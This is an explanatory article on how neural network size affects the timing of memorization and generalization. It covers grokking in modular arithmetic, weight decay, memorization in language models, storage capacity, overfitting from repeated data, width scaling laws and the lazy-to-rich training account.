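# How model size shifts the race between memorization and generalization in neural networks

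## What is the race between memorization and generalization, and how is model size measured?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to the correct answers for a set of examples, the training data. The network is usually meant to answer new examples correctly too, so researchers hold some examples back to test it. A network can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on the held-out data, because many settings of the weights fit the same training examples. Some settings store the examples one by one, while others compute the rule behind them. The size of the network changes how long training takes to reach each kind of setting.

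### Two ways to fill in a table

Most of the evidence comes from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 ordered pairs of numbers to add modulo 97. Suppose someone writes the answers in a square table, blanks out half the cells and trains a network on the rest. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) liken filling in the blanks to solving a Sudoku. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

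A memorizing solution is a setting of the weights that stores the visible cells, pair by pair. It holds no information about the blank cells, so its accuracy there is about the same as guessing. A generalizing solution computes the sum, so it can fill in every cell. Both solutions get the visible cells right, so accuracy on those cells doesn't distinguish them.

A network's weights can sometimes show whether it has memorized or generalized. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network on 1,200 strings of thirty 0s and 1s to report whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. While the network was memorizing, it had large weights on all thirty digits. Once it generalized, the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits had shrunk to almost zero.

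The rule for modular addition is less obvious. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that added numbers modulo 113. The network represented each number as an angle on a circle and added two numbers by adding their angles. For each candidate answer c, it computed cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. It did so at five frequencies w, whose waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Deleting any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the network's error, while deleting everything except the five reduced the error by 70%.

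Other generalizing solutions exist. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings led to different circuits for the same task. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a transformer multiplies by using logarithms to turn the problem into addition. "Generalizing solution" refers to a class of weight settings, and networks of different sizes may or may not find the same one.

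### Grokking

A network can memorize its training data first and generalize much later. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the division table modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely rose for the first 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. They called this late generalization grokking.

The two accuracy curves ran close together with larger training sets, but the wait grew steeply as the sets shrank. On a task of composing permutations, when the network trained on 25 to 30% of the table, each further 1% cut in training data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%.

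The jump in held-out accuracy also comes late in a gradual process. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, memorization took up the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data). The rotation circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while held-out error hardly changed. Held-out performance jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorized component faded. A generalization time measured from accuracy therefore includes the time the network takes to remove the memorized answers.

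Memorization may come first because the generalizing solution is slower to learn. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) built a simulation with one memorizing and one generalizing component, each with an adjustable strength. It produced grokking when the generalizing component was slower to learn but needed smaller weights for the same output. When they set the two learning speeds equal, held-out error fell along with training error instead of later. Because the simulation hard-codes both components, it shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but real networks may grok for other reasons. The result is still a reason to measure the relative speed of memorization and generalization.

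### Weight decay

Something has to move a network out of a memorizing solution that already fits the data. In most of these experiments it is weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. Varma and colleagues write the quantity that training minimizes as

L = L_fit + α · ½‖θ‖²

where L_fit is the error on the training data, ‖θ‖ is the overall size (the norm) of the weights and α sets the strength of the decay. Once the training data fit, L_fit is close to zero and most of what remains to gain lies in the second term. If the rule does the same job with smaller weights, training drifts toward it.

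Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, calculated how long the drift takes. Under weight decay of strength γ, the norm falls from its starting value w₀ as w₀e^(−γt), so it reaches the range w_c where generalizing solutions lie after about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ. Halving γ therefore doubles this time. In their experiment on a small artificial task, the number of steps to 95% held-out accuracy varied inversely with weight decay, as predicted, while the number to 95% training accuracy did not depend on it. Weight decay can thus change how quickly a network generalizes without changing how quickly it memorizes, so a fair comparison of network sizes has to control for it.

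Researchers still dispute whether the norm itself is the cause. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the norm at chosen values throughout training on modular addition. The networks grokked at every value, but the time they took grew exponentially with the norm. The relation changed when the network contained layer normalization, a rescaling step common in transformers, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge reports of grokking in which the norm grows. Weight decay is not always necessary either. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run, whereas Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularization. One possible reason is that Nanda and colleagues trained on the full dataset at every step, while Power and colleagues usually used random batches and found that this kind of noise helps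 generalization.

### Two times and a delay

A network can reach high training accuracy on a real task by memorizing the examples or by learning the rule, so training accuracy alone doesn't show when memorization happens. With random labels there is no rule to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of a ten-class image dataset with random ones. Standard networks still reached 99 to 100% training accuracy, while accuracy on new images stayed near 10%, the level of guessing.

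Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, use this to define the two times separately:

- **Memorization time (T_mem)** is the training time needed to reach 99% accuracy on random-label data that carry as much information as the real training set.
- **Generalization time (T_gen)** is the training time needed to reach 99% accuracy on held-out examples of the real task.

The generalization delay is the time between reaching high training accuracy and reaching high held-out accuracy in a single run on the real task. It counts as zero if the model reaches high held-out accuracy first. Because T_mem comes from a different run on different data, the delay need not equal T_gen minus T_mem. Song and Ye acknowledge that T_gen does not measure generalization alone, since some memorization probably happens during the same run.

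The thresholds are conventions and vary between papers. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, takes both times from the same run, at 99% training and 95% held-out accuracy. Truong and colleagues use 99% and 90%, and *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) sorts runs by a 90% threshold on both. The choice hardly matters when accuracy rises quickly, but it matters more when accuracy rises slowly. Song and Ye, for example, lowered the held-out threshold for the delay to 98% because some runs stayed just above that level for many epochs, and they did not want to count those runs as grokking.

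To memorize a dataset, a network needs enough room as well as enough time. Half the division table modulo 97 has 4,656 examples. Song and Ye allow 99 possible labels (97 numbers and two symbols), so a random label takes log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits to specify and the whole set takes about 31,000 bits. A network's storage capacity is the measured maximum number of bits it stores about random data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) enlarged random datasets until the stored amount stopped rising, at around 3.6 bits per parameter in their models. The capacity fraction is the number of bits in the dataset divided by the network's capacity. A fraction below one means the network has room to memorize the data, but doesn't indicate how soon it does so.

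### Width, depth and parameter count

"Larger" can mean three things. Width is the number of values that each layer passes on, depth is the number of layers, and the parameter count is the total number of adjustable weights. For a standard transformer, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the approximation

N ≈ 12 × depth × width²

so doubling the depth doubles the parameter count and doubling the width quadruples it. The network of Power and colleagues, with two layers of width 128, comes out at about 393,000, close to the 400,000 they report. Very different shapes can have similar counts: among the models of Morris and colleagues, one layer of width 128 has 469,000 parameters and eight layers of width 64 have 535,000.

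The formula leaves out embeddings, the lookup vectors that turn symbols into numbers. Embeddings are a small share of the parameters in large language models, but they can make up most of the parameters in the small networks studied in this literature. For one layer of width 32, the formula gives about 12,000 parameters, while Morris and colleagues list 80,400. Parameter counts from different papers are comparable only if they include the same components. Song and Ye, in their main experiments, and Kataria change model size only through width, so most of their findings about "size" concern wider networks.

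### Steps, epochs and computation

Comparisons of training time also depend on the unit. A step is one update of the weights, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. Nanda and colleagues used all the data at every step, so each step was one epoch, and their network needed about 10,000 of them. Power and colleagues mostly used batches of 512 examples, or about nine steps per epoch on half the division table, so a million steps would be roughly 110,000 epochs. That is about 100 times as long as the training run of Nanda and colleagues in steps, but about 11 times as long in epochs.

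The epoch is nearly useless as a unit of training time for large language models, because training passes through the data only about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model and had to locate memorization by training step instead. The model memorized different groups of text at different steps, and its performance on related tests improved later.

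Computation is the total number of arithmetic operations, which Kaplan and colleagues estimate as six times the product of parameter count, batch size and number of steps. At a fixed batch size, a network with twice the parameters must therefore finish in half the steps to use the same computation. In Kataria's experiments, doubling the width cut the steps to generalization by a factor of about 1.2 but quadrupled the computation per step, so the wider network used about 3.3 times as much computation in total. Larger networks do not always take longer to train, however. *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) reports that greater width and depth sped up transformer training, measured in both steps and wall-clock time.

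### A toy example

All the numbers below are invented. They show what can happen when someone enlarges a network and leaves the data unchanged.

| Invented case | T_mem (steps) | T_gen (steps) | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Enlarged network, case A | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Enlarged network, case B | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| Enlarged network, case C | 100 | never | no end |

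The small network learns the rule at step 400, long before it could have memorized the table. Its training accuracy rises at about the same time, because the rule also gives correct answers on the training examples. The figure of 1,000 appears only when the network is trained on random labels.

In case A, both processes are faster than before, but memorization speeds up more, so a delay of 100 steps appears where there was none. A plot of the delay against size would suggest that enlarging the network held generalization back, while a plot of held-out accuracy at step 200 would suggest that it helped. Both describe the same run correctly. The crossover size, the parameter count at which T_mem equals T_gen, lies somewhere between the sizes of the two networks. In case B, generalization speeds up by the same amount but memorization speeds up less, so the network learns the rule earlier and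 no delay appears.

Suppose each step of the enlarged network takes four times as much compute as a step of the small one. In case A, the enlarged network then generalizes after using the compute of 800 small-network steps, while the small network needs only 400. With a compute budget of 400 small-network steps, the small network has just learned the rule, and the enlarged one has taken only 100 steps, enough to memorize the table but not to generalize.

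In case C, memorization prevents generalization. The stored table fits the training data at step 100, after which the training error is too small to change the weights much. Without weight decay or some substitute, the weights stay where they are, as Liu and colleagues describe for networks that start with large weights. The small network avoided this because it learned the rule first. A researcher who stops training at step 150 cannot tell case C from case A, because in both, training accuracy is high and held-out accuracy is still low.

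## Do larger networks memorize faster?

All the enlarged networks in the toy example memorized sooner than the small one. In most experiments, too, a larger network memorizes a given dataset in fewer passes. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, partly because researchers mean different things by "memorize".

### Memorization speed in language models

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict them. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained language models of six sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, without weight decay. They counted a token in the training text as memorized if the model ranked it as the most likely token, so the share of tokens memorized is the same as training accuracy. They measured speed by how many times a model had to see each example before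 it got a chosen share of the tokens right.

On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million tokens, the number of passes needed to reach 90% memorization fell with every increase in model size. Tirumala and colleagues plotted these counts without fitting a formula to them, so the direction of the trend is better established than its rate.

Models of every size got 40% of the tokens right within the first few passes, but this is weak evidence of memorization because a model that has learned ordinary English can guess many of the tokens in text it has never seen. No model of this kind correctly guesses 90% of the tokens in unseen text, so reaching the 90% threshold requires memorization.

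The larger models also trained on larger batches, with 2 million tokens per batch compared with half a million for the smallest model. One pass through WikiText therefore gave the 13-billion-parameter model roughly 50 weight updates and the smallest model roughly 200. The larger model needed fewer passes despite getting fewer updates in each one.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, also differed, because Tirumala and colleagues followed standard recipes that lower it as models grow. As a control, they trained some of the sizes at a range of rates, and at a fixed rate the larger models still reached 90% sooner.

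The pattern was less consistent for models that fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Small models memorized faster at first, and larger ones overtook them only somewhere between 60% and 70% of the tokens.

Tirumala and colleagues also used a corpus of 39 billion tokens, which was too large for many passes. They counted the updates a model needed before it correctly predicted a given share of its current batch, and larger models again needed fewer. This is weaker evidence because a model that rarely sees a text twice has little chance to memorize it, and because the largest models processed four times as much text per update as the smallest.

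Tirumala and colleagues dated the start of overfitting to the first pass through the training data in which a model's error on held-out text rose. Larger models had generally memorized a larger share of the training text before that point, while their predictions on new text were still improving.

Tirumala and colleagues tested forgetting by training each model once on a batch of held-out text and then returning to the ordinary training data. Accuracy on the held-out batch fell quickly, then leveled off at a higher value in larger models. But this accuracy also counts tokens that a larger model would have predicted without ever seeing the batch, so better retention may explain only part of the difference.

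Later work mostly supports the main result. In *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), a larger GPT-type model memorized sooner than a smaller one, and memorization time grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and saved copies from many points in training. Over three runs per size, the larger models memorized faster but were slower to extend what they had learned to related categories.

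### When memorization happens during training

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about the same family in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They examined Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and used a stricter definition of memorization, in which a model given the first 32 tokens of a passage must reproduce the next 32 exactly. For each model they took 64 memorized passages, half of which occurred more than five times in the training data, and 64 others for comparison.

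In the 1-billion-parameter model, the error on the frequent passages had diverged from the error on the comparison passages by step 256. The error on the rare passages had diverged by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages, almost twice the share in the comparison group. Its score on a standard grammar test plateaued at about the same time. Memorization therefore developed alongside basic grammar, whereas in the modular arithmetic runs it came long before the networks learned the rule.

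Eichin and colleagues write that their results contradict the finding that larger models memorize faster, but their design is poorly suited to that question. They chose passages that each model had memorized by the end of training, so the passages differed between model sizes, and they plotted learning curves without estimating a memorization time. Tirumala and colleagues compared speed more fairly by giving every model the same text and measuring memorization over all of it.

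The two studies agree about forgetting. Eichin and colleagues calculated how much each source of change in the weights raised or lowered the error on a given passage. Updates from other training text kept raising the error on the frequent passages, which apparently stayed memorized only because they kept recurring in training. These updates raised the error much less on the rare memorized passages. Other text and weight decay did less damage in larger models, and in the largest, weight decay even helped slightly on average. The calculation is approximate because the published copies of Pythia lack some of the optimizer's internal values, which Eichin and colleagues had to estimate or omit.

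Size also changed where the models stored memorized passages. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, Eichin and colleagues could remove most of these passages by zeroing a single attention head, one of the small units that move information between tokens in a transformer. Using the same search, they found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

### Does size help more with noise than with real data?

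Model size can affect the race only if it speeds up memorization and generalization by different amounts. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained two-layer networks on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, replacing some of the images with random noise while keeping the labels. Adding units to the layers reduced the number of passes through the data needed to reach 100% training accuracy, up to a limit. The benefit stopped at a smaller network size for real images than for datasets with noise. Enlarging the dataset slowed the fitting of noise much more than the fitting of real images. Arpit and colleagues concluded that the networks were learning patterns in the real images, which made further examples partly redundant.

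If the asymmetry is general, widening a network should shorten memorization time more than generalization time, as in case A. Arpit and colleagues measured how long networks took to become accurate on real training images, not on held-out ones, so their experiment doesn't show this directly.

The asymmetry in training time may also depend on the type of noise. It was found using random images with fixed labels, whereas most work on the race uses real inputs with random labels. *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization* (Krueger et al., 2017) found that random labels took longer to fit than real data, but random inputs took less time. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), both kinds of noise took longer. As the training set grew, the number of presentations needed approached about 10 for true labels, 35 for random labels and 29 for random pixels. Under a different training schedule,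 the same network did not finish memorizing the larger sets of random pixels. The 2026 results come from a network of one width, so they do not test the asymmetry, but they suggest that the size of the asymmetry could depend on the noise and the schedule.

Song and Ye come closer to isolating the effect of width on memorization. They timed random-label training at 44 widths, from 20 to 256, with ten runs planned for each combination of width and dataset. They trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and left it on when scoring accuracy for each pass. Scoring with dropout off made memorization look 2 to 14 times faster, with the largest change in the narrowest networks. Part of the measured advantage of width, perhaps as much as a factor of seven between the extremes, therefore depends on the scoring rule.

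### How much a network can store

Morris and colleagues measured storage capacity by training transformers on sequences of random tokens. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so specifying it took log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. If a trained model gives the correct token probability p, an efficient code based on the model needs −log₂ p bits to record it. A token about which the model holds no information still needs 11 bits, while a fully memorized one needs almost none. The amount stored is the total reduction in bits across the dataset.

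The most that a model memorized on any dataset averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the precision of every weight added only about 9%. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since training may not find the weights that store the most.

In one check, Morris and colleagues trained a two-layer network of width 128 on 4,096 random sequences and varied the sequence length. The network had about 660,000 to 690,000 parameters, which gives a predicted capacity of about 2.4 million bits. With 64 tokens per sequence, the data amount to 4,096 × 64 × 11 ≈ 2.88 million bits, or 1.2 times that capacity.

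| Tokens per sequence | Bits in the dataset | Capacity fraction | Bits stored | Share stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.72 million | 0.3 | 0.72 million | 99% |
| 32 | 1.44 million | 0.6 | 1.44 million | 100% |
| 64 | 2.88 million | 1.2 | 2.29 million | 79% |
| 128 | 5.77 million | 2.4 | 2.36 million | 41% |
| 256 | 11.53 million | 4.7 | 2.44 million | 21% |

The network stores practically all of a dataset that fits within its capacity. As the dataset grows beyond that, the total amount stored stays almost constant, so the network stores fewer bits per token. Doubling the number of parameters would raise the capacity to nearly 5 million bits, enough to store all the 64-token sequences.

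A network can still run out of training time before it runs out of capacity. In another experiment, Morris and colleagues found that a network stored only about 80% as much from 4 million sequences as from smaller datasets, and about 55% as much from 8 million. They expected both amounts to keep rising with more training. Over a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step, the network saw each of the 8 million sequences only about 256 times. Song and Ye connect training time and capacity by fitting memorization time as a function of the capacity fraction.

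Real text also contains patterns that generalize, so Morris and colleagues counted only the information about a passage that a strong reference model lacked. As they enlarged the training set, this passage-specific information rose until the model was nearly full, then fell. Held-out error rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and dropped quickly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues theorize that a model without room for separate examples has to share information between them and so learns general patterns. They call this change grokking, although it appears as the dataset grows rather than as training continues, as it does in modular arithmetic.

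### Do larger models overfit repeated text sooner?

High-quality text is running short, so developers increasingly train language models on the same text several times. If larger models memorize faster, it might also take fewer passes before further repetition makes them worse at predicting new text.

Larger networks memorize faster when the amount of text is fixed. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens. Held-out error was lowest after 15.3 passes for a model with 127 million parameters and after 3.6 passes for one with 2 billion. Models with 59 million parameters or fewer showed no clear rise in error even after 64 passes.

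The trend almost disappeared when the text grew with the model. In a separate experiment, Chai and Xiong gave seven sizes, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, 2.5 different tokens per parameter. On web text the best number of passes stayed between 3.7 and 4.4, although on computer code it drifted from 3.1 down to 2.5. They summarize the cost of repetition, compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, as

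ΔL ≈ 0.02 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) × N / U

where ΔL is the extra held-out error in bits per byte, R is the number of passes, N is the parameter count and U is the number of different tokens. Ten times as many parameters on the same text raise the cost about twelvefold. Ten times as much of both leaves it unchanged. The ratio N/U is, up to a constant, the inverse of the capacity fraction, so repetition costs more when the network has more spare room.

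Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found a similar penalty using models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the penalty by about 70%. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so a well-regularized model can probably train for more passes than they reported before it overfits.

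In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens. With standard weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes over the data. Once they also tuned weight decay, to as much as 30 times the usual strength, error fell steadily with size. The larger models still did best with fewer passes, 8 for the two largest and 16 for the two smallest.

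A larger model can still be the better choice even if it overfits after fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained two models with the same amount of computation on the same 500 million tokens, one with 2.2 billion parameters for 3 passes and one with 700 million for 10. The larger model had a lower perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text), 17.7 compared with 20.4.

The pattern is different when only a small part of the data is repeated. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 10% of each model's training tokens from a repeated pool and varied the pool's size. The damage peaked at about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens for a 34-million-parameter model, and at about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for a 344-million-parameter model. At its worst, repetition wasted the equivalent of 19% of the smaller model's computation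 and 33% of the larger one's.

These peaks fit the idea that a larger model needs fewer repeats to memorize, but the pool and the length of training changed along with model size. Storage limits alone do not explain the peaks, because even at a generous 20 bits per token, the worst pool for the smaller model holds about 1 million bits, less than 1% of its capacity by Morris and colleagues' estimate.

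All these studies infer overfitting from held-out error, which is an unreliable guide to memorization. Chai and Xiong showed this by training models on each chunk of text many times in a row, instead of once per pass. The gap between error on seen and unseen text nearly closed, which would normally suggest less memorization, but held-out error was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher.

### Why might larger networks memorize faster?

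A control by Tirumala and colleagues counts against the simplest explanation for why larger models memorize faster, which is a higher learning rate. They also tested a wide range of rates, so a small model apparently could not catch up just by using a higher one. Overfitting is not a sufficient explanation either, since larger models memorized more before overfitting began.

Larger models may need fewer repeats because they forget less between them. The forgetting experiment of Tirumala and colleagues and the calculations of Eichin and colleagues both suggest this. Neither study shows that slower forgetting causes faster memorization, because neither varied the rate of forgetting while holding size constant.

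To test whether labels help a model memorize, Tirumala and colleagues added a unique identifier for every training example to the vocabulary of their 125-million-parameter model. This enlarged the model's input and output layers. The model memorized faster even when the identifiers never appeared in the text, and faster still when each example began with its own identifier. Tirumala and colleagues do not explain the first gain, which could not have come from labeling because the unused identifiers did not mark any examples.

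A more general possible explanation is that larger models have more spare capacity. If we roughly assume that storing WikiText takes 4 bits per token beyond what a model knows about English in general, the text amounts to about 410 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that would fill about 90% of the smallest model's capacity and less than 1% of the largest one's. The smallest model may have memorized slowly because it had to store the text very efficiently.

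Chai and Xiong's experiments give this idea some support. On web text, model size had almost no effect on the best number of passes when the amount of text grew in proportion to the model. However, that test concerns overfitting, not the time needed to memorize. Tirumala and colleagues used the same WikiText data for every model size, so their larger models always had more room for the text, and their results cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of room.

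## Do wider networks reach the generalizing solution sooner?

Widening a network usually shortens the time it needs to memorize. The outcome of the race also depends on how much width shortens generalization time, and the two main measurements differ widely. Doubling the width cut generalization time by a factor of about 1.2 in one study of modular arithmetic and about 4 in another. The effect of width depends on how the experimenter scales the starting weights and the learning rate, so theory does not settle how much wider networks speed up generalization.

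### Kataria's scaling law

Kataria trained networks with two hidden layers to add modulo 113 or divide modulo 97. Their widths were 128, 256 and 512, which gave them roughly 100,000 to 960,000 parameters. Kataria tested every combination of task, width, four training fractions, four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, for a total of 384 configurations. Each configuration ran once, for up to 150,000 steps, with the whole training set in every step. Of these runs, 297 reached 95% held-out accuracy, 59 did not, and the other 28 became unstable.

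Kataria fitted this formula to the 297 successful runs:

T_gen ∝ H^−0.27 × D^−2.04 × η^−0.50 × λ^−0.64

Here H is the width, D is the fraction of the table used for training, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. All the exponents are negative, so raising any of the four settings shortens generalization time. Doubling the width reduces the time by about 17% of the steps (2^−0.27 ≈ 0.83), and doubling the data cuts it to about a quarter.

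| Setting | Range tested | Exponent (standard error) | Implied speedup over the range | Rank correlation with T_gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 128 to 512 | −0.27 (0.10) | 1.5 times | −0.08 |
| Data fraction | 0.3 to 0.97 | −2.04 (0.12) | 11 times | −0.41 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.03 | −0.50 (0.04) | 5.5 times | −0.28 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 to 3 | −0.64 (0.05) | 9 times | −0.52 |

A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. Here it is −0.08, so width barely helps predict which of two runs generalized first. This is compatible with the fitted exponent. The fit estimates the effect of width with the other settings held equal, but the rank correlation does not control for those settings, and their effects are much larger than that of width.

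The width exponent is also the least certain of the four. Two standard errors either way give a range from −0.07 to −0.47, so doubling the width might reduce the steps by 5% to 28%. Changing the accuracy threshold that counts as generalization moves the exponent between −0.29 and −0.19. When Kataria repeated ten configurations with five random starts each, the times typically varied by only about 8%. A bigger problem is that three widths are too few to show whether a power law is the right shape. Kataria tested this by leaving out one width at a time and predicting its runs from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.43, about as large as the whole effect of width over the range tested.

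### Does the benefit of width depend on the other settings?

Kataria then let the effect of each setting depend on the others, which raised the share of variance explained from 73% to 82%. Width interacted with learning rate (coefficient +0.35) and with weight decay (−0.23). According to Kataria, wider networks benefit more from higher learning rates and are less sensitive to weight decay.

The published equation implies the opposite. Its exponent for the learning rate is −0.50 plus 0.35 times the logarithm of the width, so greater width brings the exponent closer to zero, and wider networks gain less from a higher learning rate. By the same reasoning, they are more sensitive to weight decay. Either the equation's signs or the interpretation must be wrong.

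The error matters because the same terms determine how much width helps. If the equation is correct and uses natural logarithms measured from their averages, which Kataria does not specify, the width exponent would be about −0.9 at the lowest learning rate and +0.3 at the highest. Widening would then speed up generalization at low rates and slow it down at high ones. If the interpretation is correct instead, the pattern reverses. Either way, the figure of −0.27 is an average over the tested settings and may not hold at any particular one.

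### What extra width costs

Wider networks need fewer steps, but not few enough to offset the extra computation in each step. The earlier estimate that doubling the width takes about 3.3 times as much computation assumes that the computation per step grows with the square of the width. Kataria gives a more exact count of 2H(3H + C) per example in each step, where H is the width and C is the number of possible answers. Because the 2HC term grows only in proportion to width, doubling the width takes about 3 times as much computation in total.

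Adding data is more efficient under the same law. Doubling the number of examples doubles the computation per step but cuts the number of steps to a quarter, so total computation falls by about half.

Kataria also concludes that about 58% of any additional computing budget should go to width, but this does not follow from the law. The 58% comes from inverting the relation between width and total computation, which gives the widest network that can generalize within a budget. At least between widths of 128 and 512, the narrowest network needs the least total computation to generalize.

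### What the law leaves out

The fit covers only networks that generalized. Settings that slow generalization also make a run more likely to hit the step limit and be excluded, so the fit may understate their effects. As a check, Kataria fitted a survival model, which treats an unfinished run as one that would have taken more than 150,000 steps. Across all 356 stable runs, every setting still had an effect in the same direction. This supports the claim that width helps, but not the value of −0.27.

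The law also describes generalization time, not the generalization delay, although Kataria writes that it predicts the delay. A larger network can generalize sooner and still have a longer delay, as in case A of the toy example.

### The lazy-to-rich account

A network's features are the quantities its hidden layers compute from the input, which its output layer combines into an answer. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that grokking happens when a network fits its training data first and changes its features later.

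In the first phase, called lazy training, the weights move so little that the network is well approximated by

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where f is the output for input x, w stands for the current weights and w₀ for the starting weights. The term ∇f(w₀, x) measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. It stays fixed, so training can only recombine the features that the network happened to start with. That may be enough to fit the training examples without capturing the rule. In the second phase, called rich training, the features themselves change and the network generalizes.

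Kumar and colleagues tested this on a small network learning a quadratic function. For inputs made of m numbers, a lazy network needs on the order of m² examples to learn such a function, while a network that changes its features needs only on the order of m. Between those two amounts of data, a network can generalize only if its features change. Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by an adjustable factor α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, which makes the network lazier. Raising α lengthened the delay before generalization, and lowering it removed the delay. The network used no weight decay and its weight norm grew during training, so a shrinking norm cannot explain this case of grokking.

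The same factor controlled the delay in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 restored it. Weight decay may therefore speed up generalization partly by moving the network out of the lazy phase.

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that a lazy network cannot generalize on modular addition unless it trains on at least some constant fraction of all possible examples, however large the modulus. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, so a lazy network would find the addition table just as hard to learn if someone shuffled the symbols, and no fixed set of features suits all the shuffled tables at once. They also prove that a lazy network can fit the training data perfectly if it is wide enough for the number of examples. In their experiments, the features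 hardly changed until the network had fitted the training data, and starting from smaller weights could remove the delay before generalization.

Other theoretical work describes the same two phases. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* proves that, with large starting weights and weak weight decay, training stays near a lazy solution for a long time and then leaves it abruptly. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and a slow one that leads away from it.

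The lazy-to-rich account probably does not cover every case. *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* reports that a network left the lazy phase well before its held-out accuracy rose. Kumar and colleagues themselves found that the transformer departed from the lazy approximation early in training and still grokked. They conclude that a move from lazy to rich training is enough to delay generalization but is not the only possible cause.

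### How scaling rules change the effect of width

Kumar and colleagues list large width among the factors that make a network lazy under common scaling rules. If width always had this effect, wider networks would generalize later, contrary to Kataria's result. Whether it does depends on how the experimenter sets the starting weights and learning rate as the network widens.

Each unit in a network multiplies n inputs from the previous layer by weights and adds up the results, where n is the width. Under standard scaling, the random starting weights have a typical size of 1/√n. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the total is about the same size at any width. The changes from training do not cancel, because they all push the output in the direction that reduces the error. Their total grows in proportion to n, so an update that suits a narrow network can be far too large for a wide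 one.

One remedy is to lower the learning rate in proportion to 1/n. This keeps the output stable, but each weight moves so little that the hidden features of a very wide network barely change. With a higher learning rate, proportional to 1/√n, the features do change, but *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the output grows as √n after a single step. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) likewise states that parts of an extremely wide network under standard scaling either diverge or stop learning.

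Maximal-update scaling avoids both problems. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* implements it for plain gradient descent by dividing the output by √n and leaving the learning rate unchanged as the network widens. The features then change by a similar amount at every width. In the lazy-to-rich account, this amounts to lowering α as the network grows, which offsets the tendency of wider networks to be lazier. The quadratic experiment already had a correction of this kind, because Kumar and colleagues divided the output by the width before multiplying it by α.

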